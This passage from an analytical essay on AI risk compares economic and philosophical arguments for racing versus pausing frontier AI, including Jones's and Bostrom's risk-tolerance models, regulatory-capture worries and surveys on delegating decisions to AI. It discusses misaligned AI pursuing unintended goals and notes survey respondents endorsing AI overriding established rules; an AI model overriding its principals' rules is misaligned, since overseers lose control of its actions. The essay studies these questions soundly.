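Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates how much risk AI's benefits would justify, which neither of Andreessen's essays does. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. In each year of use, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a probability δ (delta) of human extinction. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

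One more year of AI is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra growth is then worth g, and the expected loss of life costs δ × v. Society should continue until

v = g/δ.

By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Jones sets g at 10%, far above the historical 2%. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6).

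If δ is 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to extra consumption. How fast this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. A γ of 1 is called log utility.

| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
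| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, Jones's society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With a γ of 2, it should accept only a one-in-25 chance. If δ is 2%, it should stop at once in all three cases. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates of a safe level of risk.

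When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth adds little to the value of a life. On a scale where death is 0 and present American life is 6, the best possible life is 7 when γ is 2. A one-off gamble on infinite consumption would then be worth taking only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven, or about 14%.

Longer lives change the result because both the gain and the loss are then measured in years of life. If AI could double everyone's remaining years at today's quality of life, a person who cared only about the expected number of years would accept any risk of death up to 50%, whatever the value of γ. Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, even a society that gives the future substantial weight can tolerate large existential risks. The strongest economic argument for speed is therefore based more on medical progress than on wealth.

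In Jones's model, a society with log utility facing a 1% annual risk would reject a general halt today but want one 40 years later, when people would have more to lose.

### Bostrom: longer lives for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken the medical argument furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch gives people more expected years than never launching when

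(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He calculates that building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure concerns averages, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. He notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56, but few people would call it a success. Some of his later models reduce this problem by giving less weight to extra years in an already long life.

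The choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the initial risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
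| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The 8-month entry shows the trade-off. At an initial risk of 20%, a year of safety work at the 10% rate lowers the risk to 18%. This raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

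Bostrom's formula makes this a general rule. Let m₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At the 10% rate of progress, that is about 19%. If success brought a life expectancy of 60 years instead of 1,400, the risk would have to fall to about 6% under the same formula, so the tolerance for risk depends heavily on AI defeating ageing.

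Discounting the future also lengthens the wait, because most of the added years are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 8-month delay becomes 2.6 years. If safety doesn't improve, a 50% risk is then enough to make never launching the best choice. But if life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

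### Where Bostrom's model favours a pause

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have a working AGI, because they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. The best plan in that scenario is to pause once AGI exists, for about nine months if the initial risk is 20% and for 1.3 years if it is 50%.

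In the same model, moving fast before that point is often best. If AGI would normally take ten years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI as early as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Someone persuaded by this model would rather race than accept a permanent ban, which is Deadlock, but would prefer a short, late pause to an uninterrupted race. Bostrom favours having the leading developer use part of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

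### If future generations count

People alive today can gain centuries of life from AI, but only if it arrives before they die. Their descendants would lose little from a delay, but would never be born if humanity became extinct. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be justified from an impersonal standpoint if they made extinction less likely.

His own formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation, and this replaces the ordinary death rate of 2.5% in the formula. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9%, rather than 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, that takes 29 years instead of 8 months.

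Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also takes humanity's standpoint, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Laboratory leaders who considered only their own lifespans could therefore prefer racing at levels of danger that humanity as a whole should refuse.

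Bostrom replies that he is examining one part of ethics at a time. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the focus on existing people, though it could be one part of a more plausible view. He was answering a comment that predicted readers would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), did read it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so Bostrom's concern for people running out of time has not persuaded him.

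Accelerationists can also argue that speed protects future generations. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can then improve the odds of long-term survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk for a while. But this depends on a richer society spending the money on safety in time.

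The objection has less force against Jones's model. Counting more future people raises both the number who would die in a catastrophe and the number who would enjoy higher living standards if none occurred, so the size of the future population cancels out of the comparison. This works only because, in the simple model, a society that stops using AI never receives the rest of the growth.

### If the benefits can wait

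A society that pauses AI may still get the growth and the cures later, and only the people who die in the meantime lose them for good. That is still a heavy loss. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, although even an aligned superintelligence could not prevent all of them immediately. The benefit of a pause depends on what people achieve during it. Houlden extended Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to include safety progress during a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the best policy in some cases was to pause before continuing.

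Bostrom answers that real pauses may go wrong. A pause that comes too early could leave the public less willing to accept one later, when a pause would help more. If research on chips and algorithms continued during a pause, developers might make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. Work could move to less careful countries or to military projects, and a temporary pause could become permanent. Andreessen, who distrusts government far more, thinks only totalitarian control could enforce a ban.

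These objections concern particular pauses, and good design could meet some of them. An agreement that covered military projects and had a fixed end date would avoid two of the dangers on Bostrom's list. A person who opposes pauses only because they might fail should accept one that was certain to work. But the objection that delay leads to deaths would apply even to a perfect pause.

### If the risk is higher than accelerationists think

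Andreessen puts the risk near zero mainly because AI is not alive. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because a machine has no evolved drive to survive and no more wants than a toaster. But a system does not need to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program has no evolved drives, and it still works to defeat its opponent. People who fear misaligned AI need only assume a very capable system that pursues something its makers did not intend.

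Andreessen also complains that people who warn of catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would recognise the danger zone. It is reasonable to ask for tests, but a lack of them would not show that the risk is low. By Jones's rule, even extremely fast growth justifies using AI only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7%. To defend acceleration on that basis, Andreessen would need evidence that the risk is below that limit.

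Andreessen accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI. He would rely on existing laws and on using AI to defend against threats such as cyber and biological attacks. This is the most plausible form of the claim that building AI reduces risk, because defenders need good tools. The claim is weaker when the threat is misaligned AI, since the defensive systems might be misaligned too.

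Some accelerationists expect markets to align AI by themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon against the charge of accepting human extinction and traces the whole dispute to whether markets will do this. Customers abandon products that fail them, but this corrects only the failures they can notice and survive. Sellers also don't bear all the losses from a disaster that kills people who never bought anything.

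Bostrom says the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider doom from superintelligence almost certain. If safety work achieves nothing, even Bostrom's simplest timing model favours never launching superintelligence when the risk of doom is 99%, but it still favours launching immediately at 95%. For people who count only the expected years of life of those now alive, the prospects for safety research and life extension can matter more than the exact level of risk.

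### Estimates that could change, and acceleration as an end

Some arguments for speed would fail if the facts changed. In Jones's model, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice from 40 years of AI growth to an immediate stop. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Better evidence about risk or medicine could therefore persuade anyone who favours speed for reasons like these to accept a halt.

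Andreessen is harder to classify. He defends technology by its results, such as cures and higher wages, and evidence can test those claims. But in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he also counts advancing technology among the most virtuous things people can do, and dismisses "existential risk" as one of the names for a demoralisation campaign "against technology and against life". Someone who sees warnings as part of such a campaign may not treat a new warning as evidence.

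Verdon and bayeslord come closest to valuing acceleration as an end in itself. They write of having "faith" in the process of adaptation, and say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Critics object that the universe's tendency toward something does not make it good. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed new life. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, accelerationists reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. But if the outcome were inevitable, it would happen without their help, and a pause could only delay it.

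Evidence that racing would lead to the collapse of civilisation should still give an accelerationist of this kind a reason to accept restraint, because a collapse would leave less intelligence in the universe, which is a failure by e/acc's own standard. Evidence that racing would merely end human control might not persuade them.

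## Why do some actors fear regulation more than the race?

Some opponents of a halt do not mind slower AI but object to what would enforce a halt, such as a licensing agency, surveillance of large computing facilities or an authority with power over every country. Calls for a pause have often come with such measures. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in "giant" AI experiments. The letter's other proposals, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023), included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system and liability for harm.

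### Adding the cost of enforcement

Let B be the value that an actor places on mutual restraint itself, and let E be the cost to that actor of whatever makes everyone comply. The payoff from mutual restraint is then

R = B − E.

Nobody pays E when everyone races, so P does not change. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are now amounts rather than ranks, with T = 4, B = 3, P = 2 and S = 1:

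| Cost of enforcement, E | R = 3 − E | Ordering | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | T > P > S > R | Compromise |

The actor has the same opinion of AI in every row. It values restraint at 3 and racing at 2, so it thinks the race is a mistake. But it refuses a halt once the burden of enforcement exceeds 1, the difference between B and P. In the last row, it would rather hold back alone and be overtaken than live under the enforcer.

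Delay does the same harm however it comes about, but E depends on how the scheme is designed. The same actor can therefore be in Deadlock over a licensing agency and in a prisoner's dilemma over inspections. E also varies between actors, and it is negative for a company that profits from the rules.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry controls the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Established companies can then use the rules to keep out competitors.

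Two prominent critics from opposite sides of politics raise this worry about AI. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder at a16z, wants government to leave start-ups alone. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, campaigns against corporate monopolies. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 works by both as warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading AI firms and their profits.

In a July 2026 podcast, *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI*, Horowitz discussed the danger of a few laboratories dominating AI. His firm, a16z, had been making a similar case for years. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policies the main threat to technology start-ups. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes campaigns for oversight as an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers", a phrase that Andreessen had also used. Baptists supported bans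 on alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. The firm believes that idealists trying to protect the public are helping opportunists keep their market share.

a16z invests in start-ups, so it has a financial reason to say this. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analytics company Palantir, is in a different position because he has invested in Anthropic, one of the leading AI laboratories. He too warned that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). That outcome might have made his Anthropic shares more valuable.

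Doctorow shares this worry but draws a different conclusion. On his blog, Pluralistic (2025), he criticises economists who treat capture as inevitable and therefore argue for abolishing all regulation. He would rather stop companies from becoming more powerful than the state. In the model's terms, he wants to reduce E by breaking up the companies that could capture a regulator, which is not a preference for racing.

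Doctorow also sees less to gain from a pause than its supporters do. Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) summarise his 2026 book in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, and report his view that the investment bubble and the reorganisation of work matter more than what the technology can do. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to his cynicism about the AI safety movement and disputes the claim that the risk is invented. This disagreement affects the argument about capture, because anyone who thinks the danger is invented will see little benefit in enforcement to outweigh even a small drawback.

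### Does capture explain a pause?

The economist Alex Tabarrok said in September 2026 that regulatory capture does not explain an AI pause. Incumbents usually seek rules whose compliance costs they can afford and newcomers cannot. A pause in training frontier models, the most advanced ones, mainly restricts the companies that train them, and smaller competitors will catch up if they can keep working.

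An incumbent would find a halt more attractive if it also stopped competitors, because the halt would preserve the current ranking and, as in *Racing to Ruin*, let the incumbent keep earning from its existing products.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one, and a government power to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. That criticism is more plausible for the audits, whose fixed costs weigh most on small companies, than for the pause, which would give slower rivals time to catch up.

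People can also distrust the companies' motives and still want restraint. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but propose a way to hold safety talks.

### Limits that would crush open models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Such models are called open-weight, or more loosely open source.

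Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, an essay for a16z, that a law can ban open-source models without mentioning a ban. Their clearest example is a rule requiring developers to revoke a user's licence. Open-source licences are permanent by definition, so no open-source developer could comply.

They give two more examples from American states:

- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to guard against certain harmful misuse or modification of their models. It also asked them to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. Developers of open models have little control over what happens after release.
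- Early versions of New York's RAISE Act covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state. A developer elsewhere could not prevent a published model from being used in New York, and might decide not to publish at all.

Ramaswamy and Perault would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. They note that an American government review found that open weights added less risk than feared, and recommended monitoring those risks without restricting the weights. Other defenders of open models add a safety argument. In a July 2026 letter quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies and organisations warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and prevents outsiders from finding flaws.

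Proposals to pace AI (the usual term in 2026 for deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up) need not include any of these rules. A limit on the largest training runs would leave all published models in circulation and would affect open developers only if they wanted to train a model above the limit. As Willison reports, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although Amodei warns that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

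A long halt would still create a conflict, because open developers behind the frontier would eventually reach the limit and have to stop too. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that feared what people would build with them might want to control publication or even private computing. Enforcement would then be much more burdensome than for a short pause covering a few laboratories.

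Part of the a16z case concerns competition with China, not enforcement. Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that America must compete or lose influence over the foundations of AI. Like Andreessen's fear of China, this is a conditional racer's reason, and it would be much weaker if a halt bound Chinese developers equally.

### Global control and tyranny

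Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has made a sweeping argument against enforcement. In 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist, the biblical figure whose rise marks the start of the end times. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and expected him to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Greta Thunberg and Nick Bostrom as people whose arguments serve this figure, although Bostrom's own model of timing often favours building superintelligence early.

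The political argument does not require the theology:

1. People who fear global catastrophes tend to propose global government as the answer. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes Thiel calling it "the default political solution".
2. An authority able to stop dangerous research everywhere would have to reach everyone. Thiel points to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of such a system that already exist.
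3. Nobody could escape a world state that became tyrannical, because there would be nowhere else to go.
4. Stopping technology has its own dangers. As *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reconstructs this step, stagnation leads people to fight over a fixed pool of resources, and AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future.

The earlier example with a Deadlock boundary of 3.2% (winning worth 10, losing −4 and catastrophe −90) shows how much danger this argument could justify. Suppose that enforcing a halt brings a probability t of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. Restraint is then worth −90t, and racing is preferable when the risk of catastrophe is below

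(3 + 90t)/93.

The boundary is about 8% if t is 5%, and about 13% if t is 10%. Each extra percentage point of risk from tyranny therefore justifies accepting roughly one more point of risk from AI, so someone who thinks tyranny is more likely than an AI disaster could accept a very dangerous race.

But the calculation assumes that racing carries no risk of tyranny. A government or company that won a race to superintelligence might also gain power that nobody could resist. If that outcome were as likely after a race as after an enforced halt, the two risks would cancel and the boundary would return to 3.2%. Thiel therefore has to show that a halt is more likely than a race to end in tyranny. According to Reason, he sees American power both as a possible route to a one-world state and as the centre of resistance to it, which suggests that treaties are not the only source of the danger.

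The argument that a halt would lead to a world state is also weak. In a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, an advocate of regulation denies that the only options are an infeasible pause and sudden totalitarian rule. The commenter proposes that national governments monitor computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building international rules. Arms control provides a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites without submitting to a common government.

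In a 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe, Thiel restated his case, portraying the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who promises safety and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this figure closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments. The resemblance is a reason for caution about Thiel's argument, but does not refute it. Lichtenberg also objects that the theology closes the debate, because if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a rule is well designed. For someone who reasons this way, E is so large that no revision would make a treaty acceptable.

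### Governments that know too little or move too slowly

A more ordinary objection is that governments would regulate AI badly. The economist John Cochrane argues that regulators lack the information and foresight to do it well. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises his point that nobody foresaw the effects of innovations from the printing press to the internet, so rules written in advance would probably have addressed the wrong problems.

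The economist Tyler Cowen feared that politicians would extend a pause in AI work indefinitely. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) wrote that even a voluntary pause would attract the attention of regulators and Congress, and asked what proof would allow work to resume. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, likewise argues that there is a considerable chance society will impose what is in practice a lasting ban.

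Sacks objects to how slowly government works. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) responds in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Supporters of regulation can doubt that governments are wise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, made this point in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He complained that the post did not engage with advocates of regulation, who already know that governments often stifle progress and succumb to regulatory capture. They favour rules because they think the danger is great enough to justify these drawbacks. In the model's terms, they agree that E is high but think that the gain from restraint, B − P, is higher.

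How much a regulator must know also depends on its task. Nobody has the foresight to predict the effects of AI on employment or democracy, but checking whether a company has started a very large training run is much easier. Deciding when a pause should end is also hard, so Cowen's question is a good one. A fixed period, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days, removes the need to decide, although a legislature could still extend it.

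### Checking compliance with little central power

Actors who fear a powerful enforcer could look for ways to check compliance that depend less on one. In a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, the threat of a rival's response can sustain pacing without any government if progress does not stay hidden for too long. Companies often use new models internally long before release, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation with access to a company's internal research, could help rivals learn of progress sooner. They give METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, as an example. Rivals would punish a company through their own response, so the evaluator would not need the power to punish anyone.

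Such a scheme costs much less than a licensing agency, but it needs an evaluator that everyone trusts, and Sacks has questioned METR's independence. The scheme also cannot restrain a company in Deadlock, because such a company does not fear its rivals' return to racing.

Companies can restrain themselves in still simpler ways. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Amodei still wants the limit written into law because a company's own rule does not bind its competitors.

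International schemes are less developed. AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. That wording does not specify how intrusive the tools would be, so a person who fears enforcement cannot yet know how large E is.

### Three positions that sound alike

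"We should not have an AI pause" can express at least three different views. Adding the chance of compliance to the model separates them. Let q be the probability that an agreement holds, and suppose that everyone races if it fails. The agreement is then worth qB + (1 − q)P − E, and an actor prefers it to an open race when

q(B − P) > E.

Each view makes a different part of this condition fail:

| View | What fails | Response to a halt that was certain to hold and cost nothing to enforce |
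|---|---|---|
| Any slowdown is harmful | B is below P | Refuse |
| Slowing down is fine, but compulsion is not | E is too large | Accept, if B is above P |
| Rivals would not comply | q is too small | Accept, if B is above P |

Opposition to regulation is plain Deadlock only when an actor opposes every slowdown. Accelerationists who think delay causes deaths hold this view, and better enforcement would not change their minds.

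In September 2026, Sacks came close to the view that only compulsion is wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he said they should not ask for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline them. This is Deadlock over one form of restraint, and it leaves room for voluntary pacing, although companies that fear antitrust law may hesitate to agree to it.

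Sacks's other statements fit this view less well. In May 2026, a proposed executive order would have let companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Sacks as one of three people who led a last-minute push against it, even though the testing was voluntary. He may have expected it to become compulsory, as Cowen expected a voluntary pause would. In June he gave another reason for light regulation. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him saying that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, could lose the race because the country was only six to nine months ahead. An agreement that also bound China could answer this concern about a rival. Telling others that they may slow down also does not show that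 a person would welcome a general halt.

An actor can doubt its rivals and still strongly want a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no laboratory can slow down alone. A report described by Fudan University proposes that well-resourced laboratories in several countries pause together, subject to effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

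In the numerical example, a person with these doubts might put q at 0.2 and E at 0.3. The agreement would then be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.9, slightly less than the 2 from an open race. Raising q to 0.7 with E unchanged would make it worth 2.4, and the person would sign. The accelerationist would still refuse, and an opponent of compulsion would first ask who would do the verifying.

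## Why would anyone hand decisions to AI when competitors do not?

Organisations that use AI face a similar choice to the companies that develop it. For an insurer, a court or an army, restraint means keeping humans in charge of decisions. The equivalent of racing is full delegation, handing a whole class of decisions to AI systems with no human deciding or routinely reviewing them. An organisation might delegate because it may fall behind competitors if it waits for human approval and they don't. But it might also delegate without any competitors, if it expected AI to decide more cheaply, accurately or fairly than people. Some people even think AI should eventually take over from humanity.

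### Delegation with and without a rival

Suppose two similar insurers each choose whether people or AI will decide their customers' claims. Three quantities matter:

- b is the benefit of full delegation whatever the rival does, such as lower costs and fewer mistakes.
- c is the extra gain from being the only one to delegate, such as customers won by faster decisions. The other insurer loses the same amount.
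- h is what an insurer loses in control and accountability when it delegates.

If both keep humans in charge, nothing changes and each gets 0. The four payoffs are then:

- T = b + c − h
- R = 0
- P = b − h
- S = −c

Delegating raises an insurer's payoff from 0 to b + c − h if the rival keeps humans in charge, and from −c to b − h if the rival delegates. The gain is b + c − h in both cases, so delegation is dominant whenever h is less than b + c. An insurer with no rival would have no c to win or lose, and would delegate only if h were less than b.

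When h lies between b and b + c, an insurer therefore delegates only because it has a competitor. Both insurers delegate and both would prefer that neither did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When b exceeds h, each prefers universal delegation to universal human control, and the game is Deadlock. Suppose b is 4 and c is 3, in millions of dollars a year:

| Loss of control, h | T | R | P | S | Result |
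|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −3 | Both delegate gladly (Deadlock) |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 | Both delegate reluctantly (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | Both keep humans in charge |

A law requiring human decisions would leave each insurer $1 million better off in the middle row and $2 million worse off in the top row.

The benefit b will probably grow as AI improves. If it rose from 4 to 6, insurers with an h of 5 would move from a prisoner's dilemma to Deadlock. An organisation that delegates reluctantly at first may later oppose a return to human decisions.

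### More accurate or fairer decisions

Courts are a useful test because they don't compete for business, so c is zero. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes studies of decisions about whom to release before trial. In one, judges did especially badly with high-risk defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than they did, which suggests that the judges often reacted to irrelevant details. Another study found that replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made systematic mistakes worked better than human judgment alone.

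Not every algorithm does better than human judges. In one comparison described in the same review, recommendations from a risk score called the PSA wrongly flagged more defendants as likely reoffenders than judges did, and were unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail. The value of b may therefore have been negative for the PSA.

A low opinion of human decision-makers can also make AI attractive. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports this conclusion from an experiment in which participants chose whom to consult in 30 factual, emotional and moral situations. The options included a chatbot, a peer and a priest.

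People may think AI would make better decisions without wanting it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. About 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. For community decisions, however, only 3.7% preferred an AI that decided for them, while 49.7% preferred one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them.

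CIP also asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely endorsed reason was that humans are the ones affected. In the model's terms, these people accept that b is positive but think h is larger.

Answers about representatives vary a good deal. CIP's *Democracy and AI* describes an earlier round in which 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than *local* elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should override established rules if it calculated a better outcome. The ninth round recruited participants through an online service, and 67% were under 35, so its results do not represent any country's population.

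### How many people would delegate?

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine everyday tasks in which nobody was competing, from areas such as travel, health and personal finance, and said how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount", 16.0% were "none", and the rest fell in between.

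People were less willing to hand over personal tasks. They would hand over the whole task in 25.3% of answers about communication, but in only 10.4% about physical health and 10.0% about mental health. In nearly a third of the answers about mental health, they gave AI no role.

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People who trusted it one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation on a similar scale. People who expected to save money also wanted more automation, and those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people weigh a benefit against a personal loss.

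Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. The written answers are better evidence that people want involvement than that they want the final say. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Some people may have taken that right for granted.

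Representative surveys suggest more caution. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked Swiss adults about seven kinds of decision, surveying 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% before ChatGPT's launch to 26% after it. These levels may be out of date because AI has advanced so much since then, but the rise still counts against the assumption that people who see more capable AI will want to give it more authority.

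People who study AI and democracy can be sceptical too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 humans would be better off handing decision-making to AI agents.

The evidence on willingness to delegate is thin. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in consequential decisions. These surveys also asked individuals, but companies and governments will decide on many of the largest handovers. For example, someone who wants to be treated by a human doctor may run a hospital that would save money by using AI instead.

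### The dispute over Anthropic's views

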